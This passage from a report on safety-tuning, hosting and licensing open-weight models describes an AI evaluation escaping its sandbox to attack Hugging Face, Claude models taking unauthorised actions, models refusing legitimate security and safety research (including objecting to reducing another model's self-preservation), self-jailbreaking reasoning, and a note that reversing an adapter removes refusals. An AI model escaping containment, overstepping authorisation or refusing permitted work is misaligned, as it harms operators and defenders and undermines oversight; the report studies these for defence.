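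Whether an obstacle prevents misuse depends on who is attempting it. Zhang proposes describing a possible misuser by six attributes: technical sophistication, knowledge of the subject, organisation, infrastructure, money and time. A chemist with a grudge may know a lot about poisons but nothing about retraining models. A criminal group may have programmers and money but need results within a week. Someone who wants to send a threatening message tonight may give up after one refusal, while a patient group can wait for months.

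Safeguards that take technical skill to remove deter fewer people once others have published models without them. *Uncensored AI in the Wild* reports that one research team spent less than $200 to remove most of the safeguards from a 70-billion-parameter model. Someone who downloads an altered model today doesn't have to pay even that. They only need to know that such models exist and have a computer that can run one.

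Delay and repetition deter people more when failed attempts are visible. Wallace and colleagues estimated that gpt-oss would need 367 attempts at each professional-level hacking challenge to solve 75% of them. They thought this practical for a well-funded group searching published code for flaws on its own machines. An attacker trying to stay hidden on someone else's network would find so many attempts risky. For the same reason, a hosted endpoint should deter misuse more than a download, because each failed attempt may leave a record tied to the user's name, while someone who has downloaded the model can fail in private any number of times.

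The argument that safety changes deter misuse by making it harder therefore holds for people who act on impulse or don't know about the alternatives. It is weak for people who plan ahead, who are also the most likely to carry out a complicated attack.

### Hosting a model too large to run at home

The case for safety changes is stronger for very large models. Downloading the original doesn't help someone who can't run it, and a user of a hosted endpoint can't tamper with the weights. If a university offers a filtered version of such a model, some users may have no practical way to reach an unfiltered one.

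The altered models in public repositories suggest that hardware does limit people. In the earlier count, the most common size was about eight billion parameters. Files for a model that size take up about 16 GB and fit on a good gaming graphics card. 10a Labs found that 41% of the repositories it counted held models with three to eight billion parameters. Even at 4 bits, Kimi K3's weights take up almost 90 times as much space as those 16 GB files.

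Tampering with a large model can be harder than running it. Dombrowski and colleagues couldn't remove the safeguards from the 405-billion-parameter Llama model using their software on eight H100 GPUs. They succeeded after writing separate code for a compressed version, but could apply only one of their two kinds of removal. A team with more machines would have found it easier.

This barrier disappears if someone else will run the original model. Commercial hosts already sell access to models as large as Kimi K2.6 for a few dollars per million output tokens. Protection then depends on whether the host filters requests or checks its customers. A single reliable host that does neither removes most of the protection that the others provide.

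The adversary in OpenAI's study, with at least a million dollars for computing, could also overcome the barrier by renting enough GPUs to run and retrain Kimi K3. The barrier may not last, because small models keep improving. Wallace and colleagues warned that even small open-weight models might reach High capability if progress continued at the same pace.

Once a model's weights are public, hosting therefore adds the most protection when the model is very large, no commercial host offers it without checks, and the misuser has little money. Hosting protects more before the developer has published any weights, as with Kimi K3.1 Pro until November 2026.

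### Versions that add no new ability

An institution may also argue that its version does no harm even if it prevents little. If the version can do nothing that the original can't, and anyone can get the original, then a misuser who tampers with the safer version ends up roughly where they could have started. This is an argument about *marginal risk*, or added risk:

added risk = expected harm if the version is released − expected harm if it is not.

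Training a model only to refuse more seldom makes it more capable and often makes it slightly less so. The original R1 has been public since January 2025, so withholding RealSafe-R1 or MAI-DS-R1 would not have kept anything from a determined misuser.

However, because the original model remains available, releasing a safer version adds almost no risk but also does almost nothing to prevent determined misuse. Both this argument and the pessimistic calculation above depend on that availability, so an institution that relies on it when assessing the risks should also account for it when describing the benefits.

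The argument fails if the adaptation adds ability along with refusals. Moonshot's further training made Kimi K3.1 Pro far better than K3 at writing exploits, even though the company had removed the security material. A university that trains a model on chemistry papers and then teaches it to refuse dangerous questions may similarly publish a model that is better at chemistry and whose refusals can be removed. Connecting the model to specialist databases or laboratory software could also increase its abilities without changing the weights.

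A version can also add risk by making an existing ability easier to use. 10a Labs found that the number of new applications built on altered models started to rise quickly in mid-2025, months before the number of altered models surged. The rise in applications coincided with improvements to a service that lets people install compressed models easily. An institution that compresses a large model to run on a laptop, or offers it free without a login, may therefore increase misuse without giving the model new abilities.

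Comparing each release only with the previous best can hide a large total increase in risk. Suppose the best open-weight model scores 40 on a test of dangerous ability, and ten developers in turn each release a model that scores three points higher than the last. Each developer can truthfully describe the added risk as small, but the best score has risen to 70. Wallace and colleagues recognise this problem and recommend also considering a model's absolute capability.

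The comparison also needs an agreed baseline, which Zhang notes is often hard to establish. For a safer version of R1, the natural baseline is R1 itself. But if the original is too big for most people to run, it is fairer to compare a small compressed version with other small models. The baseline can also change after release. If a developer withdrew an original and most copies disappeared, a redistributed version might become the easiest one to find, and its resistance to tampering would matter much more.

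Before publishing its version of a model, an institution can test its claim that the version adds little risk. It can remove the refusals from private copies of the original and its own version, give them the same tests of dangerous ability, and compare the results. If its version does no better and is no easier to run, the claim is well supported. If its version scores clearly higher, extra refusal training won't solve the problem, because a determined misuser would remove that too.

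## How safety changes and research work affect each other

Refusals added for safety can stop security and safety researchers from doing their jobs, and a study can get different results from the changed model than from the original. Research can also make a model less safe, because a group that fine-tunes it for mathematics or programming may weaken its refusals without noticing.

### Refusals that block security work

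An AI agent attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, an incident that Tencent's Yao Shunyu cites in support of open models. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says that a malicious dataset ran code on one of the company's machines. The agent then collected credentials and moved through several internal clusters over a weekend, leaving a log of more than 17,000 events.

The company wanted language models to read this log, reconstruct the timeline and separate real damage from decoys. It first tried leading closed models through commercial services, but the providers' safeguards blocked the requests because the log was full of real attack commands and exploit code. Forlini (2026), in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*, identifies the models as Anthropic's Opus and Fable. The company then switched to the open-weight GLM-5.2 and finished in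 hours what would usually take days. Running the model on its own machines also kept the attack data, and the credentials in it, inside the company.

Five days after the disclosure, OpenAI (2026) reported that its own models had carried out the attack. The company had been testing them on a hacking benchmark with reduced refusals and without its usual filters, and they had looked for the answers on Hugging Face's servers. The attacking models therefore had weaker safeguards than the models the defenders first tried. A criminal who had removed the refusals from a downloaded model would have the same advantage over defenders.

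GLM-5.2's lack of refusals made it useful here, though the same trait looked like a weakness in CAISI's tests, where it refused none of the exploit-development tasks. An institution that trains such a model to refuse anything resembling an attack could make it useless to its own security staff. Still, this was one incident, and Hugging Face says it isn't arguing against safeguards on hosted models. It advises defenders to choose and check a model they can run themselves before they need it. Boudier (2026) urges corporate security teams to do the same in *Be Ready Before the Attack*.

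Campbell, Kale and colleagues (2026), in *Defensive Refusal Bias*, measured refusals on 2,390 prompts from a competition in which American student teams defend live computer systems against professional attackers. Every request was legitimate, yet three models from 2024 refused 12.2% of them overall. Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused 19.5%, GPT-4o 10.2% and the open-weight Llama 3.3 70B 6.6%. Refusal rates were highest for system hardening (43.8%), which means closing weaknesses before an attacker finds them, and malware analysis (34.3%).

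The models refused students more often when the students said they had permission. They refused 21.8% of prompts that mentioned authorisation or the defending team, compared with 11.6% of the rest. Attackers often make the same claim in jailbreaks, which may be why it backfires. When the researchers rephrased refused prompts to leave the claim out, the refusal rate on these tasks fell to 13.7%, though some of that drop could be chance, since a model may answer on a second try what it refused on the first.

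These rates include vague answers as well as open refusals, and the models are now old. None of them refused to analyse logs, the task that failed at Hugging Face two years later, probably because the students' log questions contained little attack-related language. Given the results on authorisation, an institution that hosts a model can check users' roles at login and send security staff to an endpoint with a different filter policy, instead of relying on users to explain themselves in the prompt.

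Closed-model companies do something similar. Anthropic adjusts its safeguards for people it has verified. One tier covers work such as incident response and malware analysis, and another covers authorised penetration testing. Independent researchers can apply for the first tier. OpenAI added Hugging Face to its trusted access programme after the attack. Such schemes help most if users apply before an emergency.

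### Refusals of safety research

In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) tested whether models working as research assistants in a simulated AI company would secretly sabotage safety research. They found no sabotage by any of the four models, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 and a pre-release copy of Claude Opus 4.5 frequently refused to do the work. Claude Opus 4.1 refused much less often, and GPT-5 showed no similar pattern.

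The aim of the research had the most effect on whether the two models refused to help. They objected to making another model less inclined to preserve itself or to report wrongdoing. They also sometimes said that an AI system shouldn't help train itself without human approval, a reasonable objection. The team had picked aims that provoked unusual behaviour in earlier trials, so these refusals would probably be rarer in ordinary research.

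Models also refuse research tasks outside simulations. Sonnet 4.5 declined to format text describing the test scenarios and to help edit transcripts so that models would say they were in real use while being tested. It agreed to help with the transcripts after being given a file explaining why the research was important, but an early version of Opus 4.5 still refused.

*Welfare Regard in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) is more reassuring. It ranks requests by how much a refusal would harm safety research, and reports that refusals were concentrated where the harm was low, such as requests to distress a model for no stated research purpose. The safety value of a request affected how both Claude and Kimi responded. The ranking is the paper's judgement, and other researchers might order the requests differently. The paper also points out that a model that trains other models in any way it is told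 to could do as much damage as one that refuses.

### When a changed model gives a different result

Refusals scattered through a large dataset are harder to notice than a refusal that stops work, and they can distort a study's results. Suppose a researcher uses a safety-tuned model to find threats in 1,000 forum posts, of which 200 contain one. The model refuses to process 80 of the threatening posts and 20 of the others. If the researcher excludes the refused posts, 120 of the remaining 900 contain threats, and the estimated share of threatening posts falls from 20% to 13%.

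Training can also change a model's answers even when the model refuses nothing. *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive* (Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart, 2026) compared 120 pairs of models, each a base model and an aligned version trained further to give answers people prefer, on how well they predicted more than 10,000 real human decisions. The decisions came from bargaining, persuasion, negotiation and other games with several rounds. The base models did better by nearly ten to one, whichever model family or wording the team used.

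The aligned models predicted people's choices better than the base models did in one-shot textbook games, between lotteries, and in the first round of the longer games. Shapira and colleagues suggest that alignment pushes a model towards what people ought to do according to theory. That works when the players have no history with each other. After a few rounds, people start to repay kindness and punish bad offers, and the base models predicted this better.

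The experiment tested alignment training as a whole, and safety is only one part of that. Adding refusals to a model that is already aligned would probably change its predictions less. But an economist who simulated a negotiation using only an aligned model could get a wrong result even if the model never refused.

The right version therefore depends on the question:

| Purpose of the study | Version to use |
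|---|---|
| Measure how safe the original is | The original, without added filters |
| Predict how people behave over repeated dealings | A base model, compared with its aligned version |
| Find out what a safety change did | The original and the changed version, with the same settings |
| Measure the most a model could do for a misuser | A version without refusals, in a sealed environment |
| Use a model as a tool, for example to sort documents | A safer version, after a check against the original |

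For the last purpose, the check can be short. A researcher might run 200 typical items through both versions. If none of the answers differ in a way that matters, the true rate of such differences is probably below 1.5% (three divided by the number of items). Running the original twice also helps, because a model's answers can vary between runs.

Tests of dangerous ability need a version without refusals because a refusal counts as a failure. A model that could solve 60% of the tasks but refused half of them at random would score 30%. OpenAI had turned off its filters for this reason when its models attacked Hugging Face. The test environment had no direct internet access, but the models could install software packages through an internal server. The models found a previously unknown flaw in that server's software and used it to get out of the test environment.

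Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes three incidents in which Claude models, running without cyber safeguards for an evaluation, reached real computer systems because someone had misconfigured an outside test environment. In a separate AISI test, Claude Mythos 5 was deliberately given internet access and took unauthorised actions. These were all advanced closed models, but the best open-weight models are only months behind. A research group that removes a model's refusals and gives it tools should run it on machines with no route to the internet.

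Whichever version a group uses, readers need enough detail to obtain the same one. A paper should give the maker as well as the name, since two different models are called DeepSeek-R1-Safe. It should also state the exact release or file hash, the numerical precision, any adapter, the system prompt (the host's standing instructions to the model) and whether a filter was running. In the audit of Kimi K3, for example, the filter caused most of the needless refusals on Moonshot's own service.

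Souly and colleagues set a good example by stating that they tested a pre-release copy of Opus 4.5 and marking the one comparison for which they had to use the released model. They also explain why they expect the two to behave alike, so a reader who disagrees can disregard that comparison.

### Models that talk themselves out of refusing

Harmless fine-tuning can accidentally remove much of a reasoning model's tendency to refuse harmful requests. In *Self-Jailbreaking* (ICLR 2026), Yong and Bach studied nine open-weight reasoning models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters. Developers had made these models by training ordinary chat models on mathematics, science or programming. The original chat models gave unsafe answers to fewer than 5% of the 313 harmful requests in the StrongREJECT benchmark. After the reasoning training, the models gave unsafe answers to between 60% and 95% of them, without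 any jailbreak.

The models' reasoning often showed how this happened. When Yong and Bach asked one model for a strategy to steal shoppers' credit card details, it wrote that this was a serious crime, then that the user might be a security professional testing a shop's defences, and it produced the plan. Other models wrote that a request was probably for a story or for education. One of the affected models had been trained on only 1,000 problems, and Yong and Bach found no justifications of this kind in its training data.

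The models could still recognise harm. When asked to classify the same requests, three of them labelled 95% to 99% as unsafe. The training seems to have made the models more willing to comply, and the excuses then made the requests seem less harmful.

To test whether the excuses were a cause, the team examined 102 cases. Whenever the model produced an excuse, they had it rewrite that sentence until the excuse was gone, without changing the earlier reasoning. They then measured its internal activity along two directions, one linked to compliance and the other to perceived harm. The excuses raised the compliance measure by 3.1 on average and lowered the harm measure by 2.9, while the rewritten sentences barely changed either. This would also explain why Jiang and colleagues found R1 models safer with an empty chain of thought, where the model can't make excuses.

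The excuses don't account for all the unsafe answers, since they appeared in only 20% to 60% of the successful harmful requests, depending on the model. The count of unsafe answers also used a strict threshold of 2 on a scale from 1 (completely safe) to 5. In the cases the team studied closely, about 90% of the answers scored 3, which means they outlined how to do the harmful thing.

To remedy the unsafe answers, Yong and Bach added just 50 examples from the STAR-1 safety collection to the 1,000 reasoning problems used for a seven-billion-parameter model, then repeated the training from the same starting model. The new model refused more than 95% of harmful requests on their safety tests and did as well as before on mathematics and science. Its reasoning still contained excuses for complying in about 37% of the cases where it gave a safe answer. Because these excuses persist, another round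 of training might bring the unsafe answers back, so a group should test again after every round. The tests should include XSTest, which checks for refusals of harmless requests, because the full STAR-1 collection made other models refuse too many of them.

### A patch taken from the safe model

Adding safety examples during training doesn't help a group that has downloaded someone else's fine-tuned model and doesn't have the training data. *Safety Direction Adapter* (Han and Takahashi, November 2026), from Japan's National Institute of Information and Communications Technology, describes a repair that needs no training.

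The adapter comes from the safe model that the fine-tuned one descends from. In the main version, software runs harmful and harmless prompts through the safe model and records its internal activity at the end of each prompt. It averages the activity for each group and subtracts one average from the other. The result, scaled to length 1, is a direction *v* that separates harmful prompts from harmless ones. The method then changes selected weight tables *W* in the fine-tuned model by adding

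ΔW = λ v (vᵀW),

where λ sets the strength. This stretches the part of a table's output that lies along *v* by a factor of 1 + λ and leaves the rest alone. If *v* is (1, 0) and λ is 0.2, an output of (3, 4) becomes (3.6, 4).

The change is a rank-1 adapter. Extracting the directions took one or two minutes on a single GPU, and the same adapter works on every model descended from the same safe model. With a minus sign and λ set to 1, the formula erases the direction instead, a well-known way to remove refusals. Han and Takahashi therefore recommend releasing such adapters in stages, after a review of how people might misuse them.

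The adapter was tested on eight models related to Llama 3.2 1B, each scored from 0 to 100 on four measures. Higher scores are better on all four, so a higher score for harmless requests means fewer needless refusals.

| Measure | Safe model | Fine-tuned models, average | With the adapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resisting harmful requests | 55.8 | 50.9 | 59.3 |
| Resisting cyber misuse | 61.0 | 56.1 | 59.1 |
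| Accepting harmless requests | 27.4 | 30.0 | 27.9 |
| General ability | 16.9 | 7.3 | 7.3 |
| Average of the four | 40.2 | 36.1 | 38.4 |

Fine-tuning had lowered the overall average by 4.2 points before rounding, and the adapter recovered 2.3 of them, or about 55%. That average includes general ability, which fell the most and which the adapter didn't restore at all, so the 55% isn't the share of lost safety that was recovered. On harmful requests, the patched models did better than the safe model, but they also refused more harmless requests than before the patch.

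Three of the eight models got worse overall, by 1.1 to 2.0 points, which the averages don't show. One of the three improved by 0.5 points instead when the team took the harmless prompts from a general collection of instructions, so the choice of prompts can determine whether a model improves or gets worse. Two of the eight also weren't cases of accidental damage. One was the base model from before Llama's safety training, and the other was a version whose maker had removed its refusals on purpose.

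The adapter helped less on larger models. It recovered about 10% of the gap for descendants of an eight-billion-parameter Llama model. For descendants of a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model, the average score fell slightly. Their score for resisting harmful requests rose by 5.6 points, but their score for accepting harmless ones fell by 7.6.

Small differences in these scores call for caution because the three language models that judged each answer by majority vote all agreed on only 22.4% of the items. Using a single judge could even turn the measured gain in safety into a loss. An older method, RESTA, which adds a much larger set of weight changes, also raised the small Llama models' average by 2.3 points. It gave less protection against harmful requests but slightly reduced needless refusals, so a research group working on sensitive subjects might prefer it.

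### From fine-tuning to publication

A group that plans to share a fine-tuned model should test the starting model first, because otherwise it can't tell what its training changed. The tests should cover harmful requests, harmless requests that sound alarming, and the group's research subject. If the group is training a reasoning model, it can mix a small share of safety examples into the training data from the beginning.

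After fine-tuning a model, an institution should repeat the tests it ran before, with the same prompts, settings and judge. The subject of the training predicts the results poorly. In Han and Takahashi's tests of resistance to harmful requests, a Qwen model called Sushi-Coder scored 13.5 points lower than its parent model, while a Llama model called Vikhr-Instruct scored 6.2 points higher than its parent.

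If the model has become less safe, the group can retrain it with safety examples or try an adapter. Retraining is the better choice when the group has the data and computing power, because the evidence for it is stronger, at least for reasoning models. An adapter suits a model from elsewhere. After either repair, the group has to rerun every test, including those for needless refusals and for the model's intended task. If the repair does more harm than good, the group should leave it out and try another.

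The published results should compare the starting model with the model before and after the repair, as Han and Takahashi do. Other groups can then see whether the training recipe is likely to damage their own models. The paper should also state which version produced its main findings. Otherwise, someone who downloads the repaired model and gets different results can't tell whether the repair or a mistake caused the difference.

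## Licences, access conditions and legal duties

A group that has changed and tested a model still needs the right to redistribute it. That right comes from the original model's licence, which sets out what other people may do with the weights. Some licences require only that people keep a copyright notice, while others allow only research.

### What each licence requires of a changed version

DeepSeek's R1 has the MIT licence, which lets anyone use, change or sell the model. According to ConductAtlas, a site that tracks changes to licences, people who distribute copies must include the copyright and permission notices. They don't have to describe their changes or put their own version under the same licence. Perplexity, Microsoft and Huawei could therefore publish altered versions of R1 without asking DeepSeek.

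The American company Thinking Machines Lab chose the Apache 2.0 licence for its open-weight model Inkling, as the programmer Simon Willison reports. Apache 2.0 has a few more conditions than the MIT licence, but it expressly gives users permission under any patents that the contributors hold on the work, whereas the MIT licence doesn't mention patents.

| Licence | What a changed version must carry | Limits on use |
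|---|---|---|
| MIT (DeepSeek-R1) | The copyright and permission notices | None |
| Apache 2.0 (Inkling) | The licence, the existing notices and a note in each changed file | None |
| Modified MIT (Kimi K2, 2025) | The same notices as MIT | Products with over 100 million monthly users or $20 million in monthly revenue must display the name "Kimi K2" |
| Llama 3.3 Community License | The licence, the words "Built with Llama" and a name that starts with "Llama" | Meta's list of banned uses; the largest companies need Meta's permission |
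| First LLaMA licence (2023) | The same research-only limit | Non-commercial research only |

An institution that adapts a model has to check the licences of everything that went into its version. DeepSeek built its small distilled versions of R1 from other companies' models, so anyone who changes the eight-billion-parameter version, which is based on Llama, must also follow Meta's licence terms. Training data can bring conditions too. Stanford's group gave three reasons for banning commercial use of Alpaca: LLaMA's licence, OpenAI's ban on using its output to build competing models, and Alpaca's inadequate safety measures.

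An institution that starts from a model released under an MIT or Apache licence can add restrictions. For example, it might forbid the use of its version of DeepSeek's R1 for weapons work. Those terms would cover only what the institution contributed, and anyone who disliked them could use the original R1 instead.

### Enforcing restrictions after a download

A developer can enforce a licence restriction only if it finds out that someone has broken it. Meta has a good chance of noticing if a large company builds a popular product on Llama and ignores the licence, and the company has money and a reputation to lose. Meta is very unlikely to notice a person breaking the licence on a home computer.

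The legal basis for these licences is also uncertain. They rely largely on copyright, and lawyers disagree about whether copyright protects weights, because an automatic process produces them. The developer can also rely on contract law, but then has to show that the user agreed to the terms. A download page that makes people sign in and accept the terms provides some evidence of agreement, but not for people who got the file from someone else.

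Use restrictions work best on organisations that want to obey the law, such as a hospital whose lawyers read the licence before anyone installs the model. They do little to deter people determined to misuse a model. Someone planning a poisoning, for example, already risks a long prison sentence, and the threat of a claim for breach of licence would add little to that deterrent.

### Steps between a closed service and a public download

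Since a licence gives little control after release, a developer or adapting institution may prefer to widen access gradually. Thinking Machines' *A Safe Path to Open Weights* describes stages a model can go through before anyone publishes its weights. The table adds a step in which approved applicants receive the weights themselves.

| Step | What users can do | What the provider can still do |
|---|---|---|
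| Monitored endpoint | Send prompts and read answers | Watch use, filter, cut off users |
| Hosted fine-tuning | Train the model on their own data and use the result | The same, though filters work less well |
| Weights for vetted applicants | Anything, on their own machines | Refuse new applicants and sue those who break the agreement |
| Open download | Anything | Publish warnings and corrected versions |

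Thinking Machines sells a hosted fine-tuning service, Tinker, which lets users choose the data, loss function and training procedure while the weights stay on the company's machines. The company says this keeps most of the benefits of openness, but acknowledges that fine-tuning allows worse misuse than an ordinary endpoint because a user can train refusals away. The provider can detect some of this misuse by inspecting the training data or testing each fine-tuned model before allowing its use.

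The company wants to give different groups access at different times. Defenders would get an endpoint first, so that they can patch their systems before attackers have the same model. Vetted defenders could then fine-tune the model, and vetted safety researchers would get access to its internals. The public would get a monitored service before any open download, so that the company can see what misuse people attempt while it can still respond.

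Giving weights to vetted applicants carries a substantial risk that they will leak. Meta approved researchers case by case for access to the first LLaMA in February 2023, and about a week later someone posted the files on the internet. The risk grows with the number of recipients. If each has a 1% chance of leaking the file in a year, and they act independently, the chance of at least one leak is 1 − 0.99²⁰, or about 18%, with 20 recipients and about 87% with 200. An institution that wants to support research on a model's internals can avoid distributing the weights by running the experiments on its own machines, as NDIF does.

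Thinking Machines says it will choose the most open option that the evidence supports, and it doesn't require the stages to end in an open download. It also says that a model it holds back today may become safe to publish once defences improve. The company hasn't yet said what evidence would justify each step or what would make it stop, so nobody can check whether it has followed its approach. It plans to publish a more detailed framework.

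### How Thinking Machines assessed Inkling

Inkling was Thinking Machines' first model. SiliconANGLE's *Mira Murati’s Thinking Machines drops Inkling, an open-weights model anyone can access* (2026) reports that it came out on 15 July with 975 billion parameters and uses about 41 billion of them at a time. It accepts text, images and audio. The company never presented it as the strongest model available, and Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* (2026) describes it as a bet that businesses care more about having a model they can customise. There is also a smaller version, Inkling-Small.

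Before deciding to publish the weights, Thinking Machines' own staff measured what both models knew about weapons and hacking, and whether the models could use that knowledge in realistic settings. They also tested responses to directly harmful requests, and to harmful prompts paired with harmless lookalikes in 17 languages. Like XSTest, the pairs can reveal both needless refusals of harmless prompts and failures to refuse harmful ones.

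Four outside organisations then tested Inkling before its release. Scale AI looked for violations of the company's rules, and Handshake AI examined conversations with vulnerable people, including those at risk of suicide. FAR.AI tried to draw out dangerous abilities in hacking and in chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and Apollo Research looked for sabotage and scheming.

Finally, the company fine-tuned versions of both models to comply with harmful requests and repeated the weapons and hacking tests, because it doesn't regard refusals as a lasting safeguard in a published model. These versions did about as well as other open-weight models.

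The company concluded that publishing Inkling was unlikely to add material risk, since people could already download models at least as capable in these areas. It considered this comparison necessary but not sufficient, so it also asked whether Inkling might make an existing ability easier to use, for instance because people can show it pictures or customise it cheaply. It decided that Inkling did not do so to a meaningful extent.

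The reasoning suits a model that is behind the leaders, and testing by four outside groups makes it more credible than a purely internal review. However, *A Safe Path to Open Weights* gives conclusions without scores, so readers can't judge how close Inkling came to the best open-weight models. The fine-tuning test was milder than OpenAI's for gpt-oss, because Thinking Machines mentions only training its models to comply, not to get better at biology or hacking. The company also has a commercial reason to publish, because people who like Inkling may pay to fine-tune it on Tinker.

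### DeepSeek's separate approvals

On 3 December 2026, DeepSeek published a policy of approving hosting and downloads separately, which turns a similar comparison into a rule. *DeepSeek首次写明什么情况不开源* (2026), from the Chinese news site Guancha (观察者网), reports that the 12-page summary had disappeared from DeepSeek's website by the next day. Guancha worked from copies that others had saved. DeepSeek may be revising the policy or may have dropped it, so its terms are better evidence of what the company was planning than of what it will do.

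The policy covers cyberattacks, chemical and biological risks, harmful manipulation, and loss of control over AI. In each area, DeepSeek asks what the model can do, whether it tends to do it, and whether the safeguards available in that channel reduce the risk enough. It then assigns the model to one of three levels, which 程 (2026), in *刚刚，DeepSeek改写规则！不是所有模型都能开源*, sets out in the most detail:

| Level | The model's result in one risk area | Conditions for publishing the weights |
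|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the strongest open-weight model | Ordinary safety assessment |
| L2 | At or above that model, but below the leading closed models | Analysis against fixed red lines, tests without filters, strict safeguards and approval by the ethics committee; DeepSeek also considers a staged release |
| L3 | At or above the leading closed models | No publication unless the analysis shows a margin of safety below the red lines |

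赵 (2026) reports in *DeepSeek为开源划分“门槛”* that DeepSeek grades each area separately and ignores overall rankings, so a good average can't hide a dangerous ability in one area. For example, a model could be L1 for biology and L2 for hacking. DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash already beat Kimi K3.1 Pro on Moonshot's hacking test, so a stronger successor would probably start at L2 for hacking.

At L2, DeepSeek prefers safeguards that keep working after release. This favours changes to the weights, such as data filtering, over safeguards that run on the company's servers. An institution adapting a model to give away could apply the same preference when deciding how to spend a limited budget.

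The policy's weakest part is that DeepSeek's own staff make the decisions. The ethics committee has at least seven members from the company's management, safety, legal, policy, model, product and operations teams, and it invites outside experts only when it sees a need. DeepSeek records the margin of safety for an L3 model internally, so outsiders may never learn how large it was. The levels also depend on what other companies publish, so an unchanged DeepSeek model can move from L2 to L1 if another company publishes a more dangerous one.

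程 also reports that DeepSeek's licences and terms of acceptable use cover the harms named in the policy. The standard MIT licence, which ChinaTechNews says DeepSeek uses for most of its weights, contains no limits on harmful use. DeepSeek would have to put those limits in a separate document, and people who downloaded a model under the MIT licence alone could reasonably say they never agreed to them.

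An institution can require two approvals even if DeepSeek abandons the idea. A committee that has approved a filtered campus chatbot should meet again before anyone uploads the model's weights, and should review results from tests run without the filter.

### When a modifier becomes a provider under EU law

The EU's AI Act places duties on the *provider* of a general-purpose AI model, meaning whoever develops the model, or has it developed, and puts it on the EU market under their own name. These duties include writing technical documentation, adopting a copyright policy and publishing a summary of the training data. The Act doesn't settle who has these duties after someone else modifies the model, as the law firm Orrick points out in *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025).

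The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025), published in July 2025, treat anyone who modifies a model as a provider if the change uses more than a third of the computation used to train the original. The Commission's *General FAQ* still gives this figure, and adds that a modifier who exceeds it has to document only the change and the new training data. The guidelines aren't legally binding, since only the EU's Court of Justice can give authoritative interpretations of the AI Act, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them. Later answers from the Commission's AI Office also cover modified models, and CADE's *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models under AI Act* mentions no new threshold.

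Safety fine-tuning falls far below the line, and Inkling makes a convenient example because both figures needed for the estimate are public. Raschka gives its training data as 45 trillion tokens. With six operations per active parameter per token, the original training took about

6 × (41 × 10⁹) × (45 × 10¹²) ≈ 1.1 × 10²⁵ operations,

and a third of that is about 3.7 × 10²⁴. Suppose that a university fine-tunes Inkling on 50,000 safety examples, about as many as China Unicom used, with 2,000 tokens each, and goes through them three times. That makes 300 million tokens, so the fine-tuning takes about

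6 × (41 × 10⁹) × (3 × 10⁸) ≈ 7.4 × 10¹⁹ operations.

The university's fine-tuning uses 1/50,000 of the threshold compute. Reinforcement learning would use more, because the model has to generate the answers it learns from, but even a hundredfold increase would bring the total to only 1/500 of the threshold. The university would have to fine-tune on 15 trillion tokens to reach the threshold.

Some developers don't say how much computation they used. If a modifier can't estimate it, the guidelines use a fixed threshold instead, according to the law firm Freshfields. This is a third of 10²⁵ operations if the original counts as a model with "systemic risk", the Act's term for the most capable and potentially most harmful models, and a third of 10²³ otherwise. The lower threshold is still about 450 times the university's total.

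These duties may also not apply to a group that trains a small model from scratch. The Commission generally treats a model as general-purpose only if its training took more than 10²³ operations, and the *Deep Ignorance* models took about a quarter of that.

The compute test is simple to apply, but it doesn't measure how a modification changes a model's behaviour. A short round of fine-tuning can add or remove refusals without making anyone a provider under the test. However, the Commission says that every case needs its own assessment, which leaves it some room to consider the effects of a small modification.

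### Open-source and research exemptions

Providers of open-source models don't have to write technical documentation for the authorities or for companies that build on the model, and those outside the EU don't need a representative there. They still need a copyright policy and a summary of the training data. These exemptions apply only if the licence allows anyone to use, change and share the model, so a research-only licence would probably not qualify.

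The exemption doesn't cover models with systemic risk, and the Act presumes systemic risk in any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. By the rough estimate above, Inkling is just over that figure. If so, Thinking Machines has the full set of duties despite the Apache licence, but those duties don't pass to a university that fine-tunes the model.

The Act also exempts AI that people develop and use "for the sole purpose of scientific research and development". This clearly covers a laboratory that changes R1 to study refusals and keeps the result in-house. A campus chatbot that staff also use for emails and teaching doesn't serve research alone. Published weights are a less clear case, because a university may make them for research but can't know how others will use them. The university might also argue that it isn't putting the weights on the market, because the Act uses that phrase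 for supply in the course of a commercial activity, whether paid or free. It is unclear how a court would treat either argument.

The research exemption matters more for services built on a model than for the model itself, because the compute test doesn't apply to services. A university that offers a chatbot under its own name probably counts as the provider of that system, however little it changed the weights. Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026) sets out when the duties start. Since 2 August 2026, new chatbots have had to make clear that users are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious. Since 2 December, providers have had to mark generated text, images and sound in a way that software can detect. Stricter rules for high-risk uses, including some in education, start in December 2027 and could affect a university that adapts a model to grade exams.

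The European Commission has been able to fine providers of general-purpose models since August 2026. CADE reports that the AI Office has so far relied mainly on technical discussions with companies and expects to use its formal powers when those fail. For a university that publishes a safety-tuned model, breaching the original model's licence is probably a more immediate risk than a Commission fine.

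### What to document

Most institutions that adapt models have few legal duties, but their users need more information than the law requires. DeepSeek's policy has a useful starting list of what to include in a model card, the page of information that accompanies a release. The list covers the model's version and provider, its architecture, licence and intended uses, its known limits, its training data, and how the developer handled personal information in that data. The card also confirms that DeepSeek assessed the model, summarises the results, including any from outside testers, and gives the reasons for releasing it.

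A redistributed version needs a comparison with the original as well. This is how the main entries could look for the largest RealSafe-R1 model, using its published results:

| Entry | Example |
|---|---|
| Exact original | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, with the file hashes |
| Data and method | 15,000 refusals written by R1; one pass of fine-tuning on all of them |
| Safety, original → changed | StrongREJECT 0.25 → 0.00 on plain requests, 0.73 → 0.27 under the PAIR attack |
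| Over-refusal, original → changed | Safe XSTest prompts fully refused: 4.8% → 18.8% |
| Known failures | Still complies fully with 31.8% of harmful prompts from real conversations |
| Maintenance | A named team, a contact address and the date when support ends |

The safety and over-refusal rows belong next to each other, so that a toxicologist learns about the needless refusals before downloading the model.

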